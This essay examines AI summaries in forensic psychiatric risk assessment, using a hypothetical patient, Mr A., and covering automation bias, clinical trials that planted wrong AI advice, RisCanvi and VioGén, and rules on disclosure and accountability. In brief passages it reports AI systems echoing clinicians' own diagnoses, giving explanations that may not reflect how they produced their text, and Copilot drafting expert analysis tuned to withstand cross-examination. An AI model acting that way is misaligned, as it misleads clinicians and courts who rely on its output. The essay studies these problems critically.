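Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) treats these as two kinds of error, and Mr A.'s summary could cause both. The psychologist might copy the false threat into the formulation because the system reported it. The summary might also leave out an old letter from Mr A.'s brother describing how Mr A. used to hide his tablets, and the psychologist would then have no reason to look for it.

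Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed this reliance to limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If they are right, the clinicians with the heaviest caseloads, who gain most from a summary, are the least likely to check it.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. From the file alone, the psychologist might have rated Mr A.'s violent ideation as "not present". After seeing that the system had rated it "present", they might settle on "possibly or partially present". They would feel that they had corrected the system, even though their rating had moved towards its answer.

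People also anchor on one another's opinions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate under either label. So an assistant psychologist's summary could also sway the clinician.

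Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to give it more credit. A psychologist who has just read about the threat might interpret Mr A.'s irritability in the interview as hostility, and not ask who else was on the ward that night. The belief can come from a machine, a colleague or the clinician's own first impression. Hudon cites a 2025 review of 24 forensic psychiatry studies, in which confirmation bias was among the most frequently discussed of ten biases.

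Relying on machine-prepared evidence can also erode clinicians' skills over time. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* distinguishes "deskilling" (losing an ability) from "never-skilling" (failing to develop it). A psychologist who has read 200 files may know that corrections often end up in incident forms. A trainee who has only read summaries may never learn this, and so won't know where to look when a summary seems wrong.

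### Trials with faulty advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how doctors respond to errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

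*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received faulty advice in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases for doctors who received the faulty advice, against 90.5 per cent for the others. If these averages cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations did no harm, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 points in the cases where they appeared.

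*When AI steers clinicians wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model. Their training did not fully protect them from being misled. It may have helped somewhat, but without an untrained group, the trial could not test this.

Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

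Two newer studies found doctors much harder to mislead. One, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested an AI tool for skin conditions on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, when the AI was wrong but gave a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 per cent while the doctors' held steady. The doctors still deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

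The other was a lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could check the prediction against the slide, whereas a psychologist working from a summary of Mr A.'s file does not see the whole file.

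### How far diagnosis resembles risk assessment

A doctor in one of these diagnostic trials and a psychologist rating Mr A. both match evidence to categories and receive advice in confident prose. But a written case fits on a page or two, so the doctor can check the advice against every available fact, while the psychologist may have only the facts that the system selected. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that the trials could underestimate how much psychologists defer to the system's advice.

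Other differences suggest that the harm may be smaller in practice than in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The doctors in the trial worked alone, for minutes at a time, and without a patient. An assessor using the HCR-20V3 interviews Mr A. and discusses him with a team, whose members may remember that staff wrongly accused him. Half of the cases in the trial also contained errors, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, so the average harm would overstate the harm from a more accurate system.

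Another difference is that a doctor often learns within days that a diagnosis was wrong. If the team refuses Mr A. leave because of the false threat, he will have no chance to show that he was safe, so nothing will reveal the mistake.

The experiment closest to risk assessment is *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024). Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would commit a new crime and return to prison, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prisons use. Some participants were professionals who work with the tool. The preprint, *A Comparative User Study* (2022), reports that the help consistently made predictions more accurate. One of the researchers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, is among RisCanvi's main creators. The score was also informative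 on average, so the result doesn't show how a misleading summary would affect predictions.

### RisCanvi and VioGén

In Catalan prisons, staff interview each prisoner every six months and rate up to 43 items, and RisCanvi turns the ratings into a low, medium or high risk level. The prisons use the result in decisions such as whether to grant short leave. About 100 of the 750 daily users act as validators, who decide whether the result fits the case. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports an official's estimate that the validators and the tool match "in 95% of cases, if not more", but he cited no published count.

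Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. It adds up weighted answers to a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines what protection she receives. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers can raise the level but leave it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

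The evidence for this second 95 per cent figure is weak. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas relied on limited data. Officials gave the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the old result. Eticas had offered to do an internal audit, but none took place, so it worked from outside.

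Both tools make serious mistakes that staff seem to have left in place. The Star reports that VioGén had rated 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings at negligible or low risk. In Catalonia, an outside researcher calculated that 82 per cent of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The tool had given a medium or high rating to 43 per cent of the prisoners who did not reoffend, so validators who changed 5 per cent of ratings could have corrected only a few of these errors.

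Even so, 95 per cent agreement doesn't prove that staff deferred to the tools. If validators working without RisCanvi would have reached the same level as the tool in 94 per cent of cases, the tool raised agreement by one percentage point. If they would have done so in 75 per cent, it raised agreement by 20 points. None of these reports gives the agreement rate for unaided judgements.

Some agreement between staff and RisCanvi is to be expected because the program calculates its result from ratings that staff entered. A psychologist who thinks the result is too low could also change item ratings until the risk level rises. The records would then show agreement, although the psychologist had in effect overruled the tool.

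Staff may also record agreement with a tool while privately disagreeing. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials who override a tool must justify it in writing and take the blame if the person reoffends, whereas those who follow it can blame the statistics. This is plausible, but he relies on legal and institutional documents and did not measure any decisions. Confusion could have the same effect, because it is hard to dispute a result without knowing where it came from. In an audit reported by Euronews (2024), frontline staff told interviewers they were unsure how RisCanvi's final risk level is set.

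To detect deference, researchers need cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors found such cases at a child maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault had caused the tool to show incorrect scores. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations after its introduction, but staff appropriately overrode it in many of the cases with an incorrect score.

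### When people ignore good advice

Clinicians can also do worse by trusting the machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, median scores among the 50 doctors were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

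*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, including predictions of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, so rejecting correct advice was a bigger problem in these data than accepting wrong advice.

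The same could happen to Mr A. if the machine works well. It might find the review that cleared him, but a psychologist who remembers the alarm on the ward might dismiss the review. A warning to distrust the machine would then harm him.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Source-linked output makes checking easier, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking is easy compared with doing the task alone. But a link can also make a wrong statement look reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

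The citations mattered most when the system was wrong and the doctor had been right. When no citation seemed to support the system's answer, doctors kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the citations, so harder questions may have both produced more convincing citations and made doctors less confident.

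A link to the night nurse's note would be at least as persuasive, but it would help Mr A. only if it also led to the later review.

Clinicians can guard against anchoring by recording their own rating before they see the machine's, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75 per cent. Because the model was usually right, following it did little harm, so the trial provides little evidence on whether going first protects doctors from bad advice. It does suggest that going first adds little time, an average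 of 57 seconds per case.

However, clinicians who answer before seeing the system's answer can still be misled by it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the doctors had committed to an answer first, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the system contradicted.

The machine also has to reach its answer without seeing the clinician's. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's views. Yet in a sample of cases where it had the doctor's three diagnoses, its list included all three 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it didn't have them. If the psychologist pasted their ratings of Mr A. into the prompt, the system's agreement would be very weak evidence that the ratings were right.

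Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge separately, and that a second person decides whenever they disagree. They simulated this method by combining people's unaided answers with the AI's. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Compared with giving advice, it was about 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, it would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. A second person decided in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, which for 20 risk factors would mean roughly 4 to 10 extra ratings per patient.

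These measures protect against the influence of a suggested rating, but not against a selective summary. If two psychologists and a model rate Mr A. from a summary that omits his brother's letter, they may agree that he takes his medication reliably, and nobody will ask for a second opinion.

A hospital could require the system to show the evidence against each rating beside the evidence for it, such as the review beside the night nurse's note. The 2025 review that Hudon cites concluded that structured methods are more promising than self-awareness for countering bias, which supports using a compulsory field rather than a reminder to keep an open mind. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. None of the trials described here compared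 one-sided evidence with evidence for and against. An entry of "none found" could also falsely reassure the psychologist if the search had missed the review.

Warnings about individual outputs have better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy information from that of the traffic light. In Mr A.'s case, three models that saw only the summary would be no better able than the psychologist to tell that a letter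 was missing.

A hospital could test whether clinicians are checking machine summaries by adding ten false statements to summaries of mock files and asking clinicians to find the mistakes. If they found 6 of the 10 planted mistakes and 12 of the machine's own, a rough estimate would be that the machine had made 20 and the clinicians had missed 8 of them. This assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to spot as real ones. With only ten planted, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure reliance. It is still unknown whether regular tests would make clinicians more careful.

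To find omissions, somebody has to read whole files without the summaries and then compare the two. If a hospital did this for 10 of its 50 patients, and one summary in ten lacked a serious fact, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such summary. It could then correct the system for everyone, and trainees would get practice in reading files. However, Mr A. has a four in five chance of being left out of the sample.

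### How checking reduces the time saved

These checks use up some of the time that the machine saves. Suppose the psychologist reads 50 pages an hour, so that Mr A.'s file takes 40 hours. The system's summary contains 200 source-linked statements and takes 2 hours to read. Opening a source and comparing it with the statement takes 3 minutes. The hours saved per patient are then:

hours saved = R − S − nt − qR

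R is the time to read the file, S is the time to read the summary, n is the number of statements checked, t is the time per check in hours, and q is the share of files that somebody also reads in full.

| Procedure | Hours per patient | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the summary only | 2 | 38 |
| Check all 200 statements as well | 12 | 28 |
| Also read one file in five in full | 20 | 20 |
| Read every file in full first, then check the summary | 52 | −12 |

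The procedure in the last row is close to the one that Acklin and colleagues recommend. It may improve the assessment, but it takes longer than working without a machine.

The time saved in the third row depends heavily on how quickly the psychologist can check a statement. If each check took 9 minutes instead of 3, perhaps because the links opened a 60-page scan instead of the right page, none of the 20 hours would be saved. At 3 minutes each, checking only the 40 most important statements would take 2 hours instead of 10. But the psychologist would have to choose those 40 from the summary, and so would again rely on the machine's selection.

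Evidence from medicine suggests that the time savings are not guaranteed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of time and found that clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with a language model, with a confidence interval from 4.18 minutes less to 4.97 more. It also reported factual error rates of about 26 to 36 per cent. Three studies are too few to predict what would happen with a 2,000-page file, where there is much more reading to save. But if a hospital counts on saving 38 hours per patient and gives its psychologists more patients to match, they will have no time for the checks.

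## Professional accountability for the judgement

Suppose the psychologist has no time for the checks and signs Mr A.'s report with the false threat still in it. Everyone would agree that the psychologist is accountable for the report, but they could mean four different things:

- Authorship: the psychologist weighed the evidence and formed the opinion.
- Explanation: the psychologist can say which facts led to the conclusion, and why other facts didn't change it.
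- Answerability: a regulator, court or employer can question the psychologist and impose a penalty.
- Liability: the psychologist, or an employer or insurer, pays if the report causes harm.

A psychologist who signs a risk assessment is answerable for it and may be liable, even if they didn't write it. If the system wrote the formulation and the psychologist only corrected two dates, they did not form the opinion and may be unable to explain why it gives more weight to Mr A.'s medication than to his poor employment record.

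The psychologist could also study the AI's formulation for an hour and defend it quite well without ever having formed the opinion themselves. One way to check whether they weighed the evidence is to ask what would change the conclusion, for example how the leave recommendation would differ if the night nurse had been right about the threat. A psychologist who weighed the evidence can answer, while one who only learned the AI's argument might have to consult the AI again.

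Supervisors already sign reports that trainees have drafted, and they can ask the trainees what they read and why they discounted some of it. A clinician can ask a language model the same questions, but its answers may not reflect how it produced the text.

### Experts who could not stand behind their evidence

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) describes an English family court case, Cornwall Council v M and F, in which an expert stood by a report that AI had helped write. The council wanted care orders for three children, and the expert, an independent social worker, wrote several reports. She did not mention AI in the original report. She later said that Microsoft Copilot had helped her organise information and draft the text but had done no analysis, and that she had verified everything and took full responsibility.

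She said in the witness box that Copilot had generated the whole of one report from her notes. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's remarks on its own drafting, including a comment that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination.

The judge accepted that the notes were hers and saw no significant problem with using Copilot in a closed system for transcription and grammar. But Copilot had produced the analysis and structure of the report, and the writing did not sound like her. The leftover remarks showed that she had not checked the text properly. The court placed no significant weight on her evidence, partly because it also found that her written and spoken evidence lacked rigour, so the case can't show how much AI drafting alone would have damaged her credibility.

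Family court rules require experts to identify whoever carried out a test, examination or interview. The judge thought that using AI could be like involving a third party, depending on what the AI did. By that reasoning, if a chatbot took Mr A.'s medication history, the expert should name it in the report, as they would an assistant psychologist.

Experts can also form their own opinion but be unable to explain part of its basis. In Abbott v MOD, another 2026 case that the law firm mentions, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because the court could not tell how the tool had reached its results. The Expert Witness Institute describes an American expert who used Copilot only to check his calculations but couldn't recall his prompts, name Copilot's sources or explain its output.

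### What a forensic expert must be able to do

Hudon draws on two sets of professional guidelines that predate ChatGPT. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's ethics guidelines (2005) ask forensic psychiatrists to be honest and as objective as they can, to use all the data they have, and to make clear which information they have verified. The Canadian Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's report-writing guidelines (2022) also ask them to document omissions, disclose limitations and connect the data explicitly to the final opinion.

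"Mr A. threatened a patient" presents an unverified claim as a fact, whereas "A night nurse recorded a threat by Mr A., and a later review found that another patient had made it" shows where each claim came from. The psychologist should take the same care with reassuring statements, for example by saying that "four years without violence" is partly an inference from the absence of incident reports.

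The duty to use all available data is harder to reconcile with machine help. If the system searched all 2,000 pages and the psychologist read 150, it is debatable whether the report meets that standard. Hospitals already let assistants review files, so the duty can't sensibly require the expert to read every page. But the psychologist could follow the Canadian guidelines and state that they read 150 pages and relied on a machine summary for the rest. A leave panel could then decide how far to trust the report, which it couldn't do if the report listed the whole file under "documents reviewed".

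The psychologist must also explain in the report each step from the facts to the opinion. Mr A. was psychotic and off his medication during both assaults, and staff have recorded no violence since he resumed it. The psychologist infers that untreated psychosis leads to his violence, and concludes that a short escorted outing carries a low risk if staff watch him take his tablets. The report should also address the possibility that the locked ward, rather than the medication, has prevented further violence.

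If the same assessment came before a tribunal, Mr A.'s lawyer could question every step. The lawyer could ask how the psychologist knows that Mr A. swallowed the tablets, whether the psychologist read the nurse's note or only the summary, and why the report mentions the threat but not the review. A psychologist who knows the evidence can answer, or can admit a mistake and revise the opinion, but one who knows only the summary may not even understand why the lawyer is asking about a review.

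### What current guidance permits and forbids

Expert witnesses have begun using AI despite having little guidance. The law firm Kennedys reports in *AI* that 20 per cent of expert witnesses surveyed by the training company Bond Solon had used AI in that role, up from 9.31 per cent a year earlier. Most of these users wanted help with research. Of all respondents, 89 per cent thought experts needed specific guidance. The survey, published in November 2025, was not limited to psychologists.

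The Academy of Experts has since published *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), Canada's Federal Court set out rules for documents that parties file, and its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still refers parties to those rules. The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) are not binding, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge a psychologist's competence.

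Judges in England and Wales have their own guidance. *Судді можуть працювати з ШІ, але експерти — ні* ("Judges may work with AI, but experts may not"), a Ukrainian news article from SUD.UA, reports remarks about it by the High Court judge Mr Justice Waksman.

| Guidance | Permits | Requires | Forbids or warns against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Academy of Experts | Low-risk help, such as organising documents; high-risk uses with safeguards | Human oversight, records, and telling the instructing lawyers about high-risk uses | AI writing the whole report; confidential case data in public AI tools |
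| Federal Court of Canada | AI-generated content in litigation documents | A declaration in the first paragraph; for expert reports, disclosure in the summary of methods | Relying on AI-generated content without verifying it |
| Judges' guidance in England and Wales, as SUD.UA and Hudon describe it | Use by judges, for example to summarise expert material | A final decision that is the judge's own | Confidential information in public chatbots; using them for research that the judge can't verify |
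| American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance, as Hudon describes it | Support with care and administration | Practical safeguards, with the clinician supervising, explaining and verifying | Treating the AI as responsible |
| New Zealand Psychologists Board | AI as a tool that the psychologist works with | Review of all output; informed consent if AI plays a substantial role | Delegating services or opinions exclusively to AI |

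The Academy of Experts is inconsistent about opinions drafted by AI. Its table of examples rates them an "extreme" risk because the expert's opinion must be their own. Its main text lists generating the expert's opinion as only high-risk, and experts may proceed with a high-risk use if they tell the instructing lawyers and nobody objects. A psychologist who used AI to draft Mr A.'s formulation could cite the main text in defence, but an opposing lawyer could cite the table against them.

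The Academy of Experts rates summarising documents as low-risk only if they aren't sensitive, and Mr A.'s file is a psychiatric record. Using sensitive personal data in an AI tool is high-risk in itself, and so is using AI to help form an opinion that could significantly affect someone's fundamental rights. Almost any use of AI on his file would therefore be high-risk, including the organising that Acklin and colleagues consider suitable for AI.

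The New Zealand rule is less strict because it only bars psychologists from delegating "exclusively" to AI. A psychologist who accepted 19 machine ratings and changed one could claim to have complied. But the Board expects psychologists to tell clients at the consent stage if AI is the main method of reasoning, or if they follow its results with little input of their own.

### When an expert must disclose the use of AI

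The Federal Court requires parties to declare content that AI created. They need not declare AI that only suggested changes or criticised a draft, provided a person considered the suggestions and made the changes. Expert reports are exempt because the court expects experts to disclose their use of AI when they summarise their methods. The court promises not to hold a declaration against anyone. Schmitz (2024) reports in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* that some lawyers and litigants still failed to comply, and that within a year judges were explaining the rules on YouTube.

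A newer proposal for England and Wales would cover more of the preparation of expert reports. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, issued its final report on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The Council recommends that experts declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026), the declaration should give enough information for others to scrutinise the evidence, including the method and possibly the tool's name.

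According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, "influence" can include affecting which content the author selects. If an AI selected 40 facts from Mr A.'s file for a summary, that would probably count, even if the psychologist wrote every word of the report. This fits the argument that selecting facts already gives them weight. However, the proposal covers only civil proceedings, which do not include a leave request to the Ministry of Justice.

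The Council would be stricter with witnesses of fact, who would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. If Mr A. sued the hospital over the false accusation, the night nurse could not use AI to improve her account of that night, but the psychologist could use it and disclose it.

Ontario has a narrower rule that applies whether or not anyone used AI. According to Osler's *Artificial advocacy*, everyone who files an expert report must certify that the authorities it cites are authentic. Experts don't have to certify the evidence that others gave them to analyse, so the rule would apply to an invented journal article but not to an error in a ward note.

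SUD.UA reports Waksman's view that judges need not disclose their use of AI, whereas an expert who lets AI produce the answer loses their independence. He called it a gross breach of duty for a lawyer to press an expert to start from an AI-generated draft, and was troubled that 14 per cent of experts in a survey would accept such an instruction. There is a reasonable case for treating judges and experts differently, since the expert's opinion is evidence that the parties need to test, while the judge gives reasons for the decision. But a judge's AI summary could omit the psychologist's warning that the threat was disputed, without either side knowing.

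### Blaming clinicians for errors they could not detect

A common objection to holding clinicians responsible is that they will be blamed for errors they had no way of finding. If the AI's summary omits the letter about Mr A. hiding his tablets, the psychologist could check every statement in it and find nothing wrong. The psychologist's name is on the report, even though the hospital chose the system and set the caseload, and the developer probably knows more about how the system fails.

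How much blame the psychologist deserves depends on why the fact was missing. If the summary cited the night nurse's note and the review was the next document in the folder, the psychologist should have found the review. If the hospital never connected its incident forms to the system and told nobody, the hospital is mainly at fault. If the developer released an update that skipped scanned pages and didn't warn its customers, the developer should answer for the omissions. If the hospital allowed 3 hours for an assessment that takes 12 to check properly, it is at least partly to blame for the missed checks.

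The hospital should share responsibility for a risk assessment with the psychologist, but it can share only answerability and liability. It can pay compensation or accept a regulator's criticism, but it can't form the psychologist's opinion after the event. It would be unfair to punish a psychologist who missed a relevant letter through no fault of their own, but their opinion is still based on incomplete evidence, so it would be unsafe for the clinical team to rely on it.

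Sharing responsibility can also lead each party to assume that another has done the checking. The Civil Justice Council wants the rules to make clear that a specific professional must take responsibility for lawyers' documents. A hospital could make one person responsible for loading the complete file, another for testing the system, and the psychologist for the opinion.

Local testing would give the psychologist a better reason to trust the system, and Hudon recommends it before any live use. He notes that some AI tools fall outside medical device regulation, which often leaves the organisation and ultimately the professional to validate them. A psychologist can't do this alone, because it takes many files. If a hospital tested the system on 30 mock files and found no serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.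 Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 files with no serious omissions.

The Academy of Experts tells experts to use the latest version of a tool, but the hospital's test results apply only to the version it tested. After an update, the hospital would have to repeat the tests or keep the older version and be ready to explain why.

The New Zealand Psychologists Board warns that ignorance of how a tool uses data is no defence to a complaint. It expects psychologists to know enough about a tool's purpose, accuracy, privacy and bias, but not to be experts in the technology, and asks only for what is "reasonable and realistic". That standard would seem to protect a psychologist who did the agreed checks and missed an omission that those checks could not reveal.

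### Records that another expert could follow

Without records, nobody can tell whether an omission was the fault of the psychologist, the hospital or the developer. For a second psychologist to reconstruct Mr A.'s assessment, the file would need to include:

- the product, model version and settings, with the date of each run
- the reasons for using AI and the tasks it performed
- every document the system received, and any it could not open
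- the exact prompts, including any guide to the instrument's definitions
- the original output, before anyone edited it
- the documents that the psychologist read personally
- the psychologist's own ratings, and whether they made them before seeing the machine's
- what the psychologist accepted, changed or rejected, and why
- the checks made, the local test results and the known limitations
- the names of the person who reviewed the output and the person who signed the report

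Between them, Hudon and The Academy of Experts ask for much of this. Hudon would keep the prompt's class or template, whereas the Academy wants the specific prompts kept for high-risk uses. The Academy's rule is safer because a template might read "list the evidence for violent ideation" without showing that the psychologist had added "he threatened someone last year".

The original output matters because a second psychologist may not be able to reproduce it. Developers withdraw old models, and ChatGPT-4o gave different ratings for Mr Z. when Acklin and colleagues ran the same case again.

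The list of documents the system could not open would show whether the review was missing from the start. If it was, the hospital should look for similar gaps in other patients' files. If the system received the review but left it out of the summary, the hospital should investigate the search or the model. If the review was in the summary and the psychologist deleted it, the hospital should find out why.

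Even a complete record can't prove authorship. It might show that the psychologist had the nurse's note open for 40 seconds, but not whether they thought about it. Keeping such a record could also lead the psychologist to write less down. If the record shows that they changed violent ideation from "not present" to "partially present" after seeing the machine's rating, Mr A.'s lawyer will ask what new evidence justified the change. That is a fair question, and Mr A. couldn't ask it if the hospital kept only the final report.

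### Notice, confidentiality and correction

The American ethics guidelines include a duty to explain an evaluation's purpose and the limits of confidentiality, and call for consent where necessary and feasible. A useful notice would tell Mr A. that software will search and summarise his file, and who will be able to see the contents. It would also explain that the psychologist will check the results and form the opinion, but he doesn't need to know how a language model works.

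The New Zealand Psychologists Board accepts that psychologists may not need to disclose AI that merely supplements their reasoning, but suggests it may be wise to do so while AI is still unfamiliar. It also says people who refuse AI should not be disadvantaged. If it isn't practical to provide a service without AI, the psychologist should explain this and try to refer the person elsewhere.

A detained patient can't easily go elsewhere. If the hospital has planned its staffing around a 12-hour assessment, and reading the file without AI takes 40 hours, refusing the use of AI could delay Mr A.'s leave by weeks. He may agree to it only to avoid that delay. To make refusal a real option, the hospital would have to reserve time for assessments without AI and give him the same decision date whether or not he agrees.

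The Board sets stricter conditions for using identifying information for purposes that serve the tool, such as training it. The person must know the risks, have time to reflect, give express consent and not be in a vulnerable position. Mr A. is detained and wants something from the people who would ask for his consent, so the hospital shouldn't ask him.

Confidentiality also covers people who gave information about Mr A., and the American guidelines require notice to them too. That would include his brother if the psychologist interviewed him. The brother may have spoken freely to a psychologist without expecting his words to go into an outside company's system. A closed system reduces that risk, but a summary could still reveal to Mr A. that his brother had reported him for hiding tablets.

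Mr A. should also have a chance to correct the facts before anyone uses them. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's expectations, which the Board passes on, include procedures to ensure that information is accurate and that people can access it. The psychologist could remove anything that would expose a confidential source from the list of incidents, then go through the list with him before completing the ratings, so that he could dispute the threat.

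He can't insist that the psychologist change an opinion just because he dislikes it. If he thinks his insight is better than the report suggests, the psychologist can record his disagreement and his reasons. The threat is different, because the hospital has established that the nurse named the wrong man.

The hospital should keep the nurse's note, because it accurately records what she believed that night, but attach the review to it and correct any later reports that repeated the accusation. The psychologist would then run the summary again, reconsider any rating that relied on the threat, and tell everyone who received the earlier version. If a leave panel had already refused Mr A. because of the threat, it should reconsider his request.

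## How the law distinguishes preparing a decision from making one

Much like Acklin and colleagues, several laws distinguish software that helps to prepare a decision about a person from software that makes or shapes the decision. They use different tests, so a system that summarises Mr A.'s file and suggests a risk level could satisfy one law and break another. The test is mainly the system's task under the European Union's AI Act, how much the decision depends on the system's output under data protection law, and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation under American medical device law.

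### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

Most of the strict duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Mr A.'s hospital is in England, where the Act doesn't normally apply, so we will assume for now that it is in the Netherlands.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The use closest to Mr A.'s case, listed under law enforcement, is assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, when this is done by or on behalf of a law enforcement authority. Health care is not one of the eight areas. The annex covers eligibility for public health services and the triage of emergency patients, but neither of these includes a decision about leave.

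It is therefore unclear whether a hospital's HCR-20V3 assessment would count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, give examples of this use from police stations, probation services, prisons and criminal courts. An outside body acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates work to it or asks for its support in a specific case. If a prosecutor asked the hospital for a risk report on Mr A., that would probably count. The hospital's own assessment for leave might not, although it would draw on the same file and could keep him detained just as long.

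If the use does count, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) can still claim an exemption. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds, including that the system performs "a preparatory task to an assessment". The Act's recitals mention indexing and searching as examples. In one of the Commission's own examples, a system that collects and pre-sorts convictions, probation reports and other records into a case file for human officers would be exempt. That work is close to the first step of an SPJ assessment. A system that checks a probation officer's risk form for empty fields or mismatched dates would also be exempt.

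An example about visa applications shows the limits of the exemption most clearly. Software may scan the documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, label them "useful" or "less useful", or assess credibility. By analogy, a system could file the night nurse's note under "incident reports" and the later review under "investigations", but it could not drop the note on the grounds that the review had discredited it. The European Commission says labels and rankings of this kind are likely to have a broader impact on the assessment, which supports the argument that selecting facts already gives them weight.

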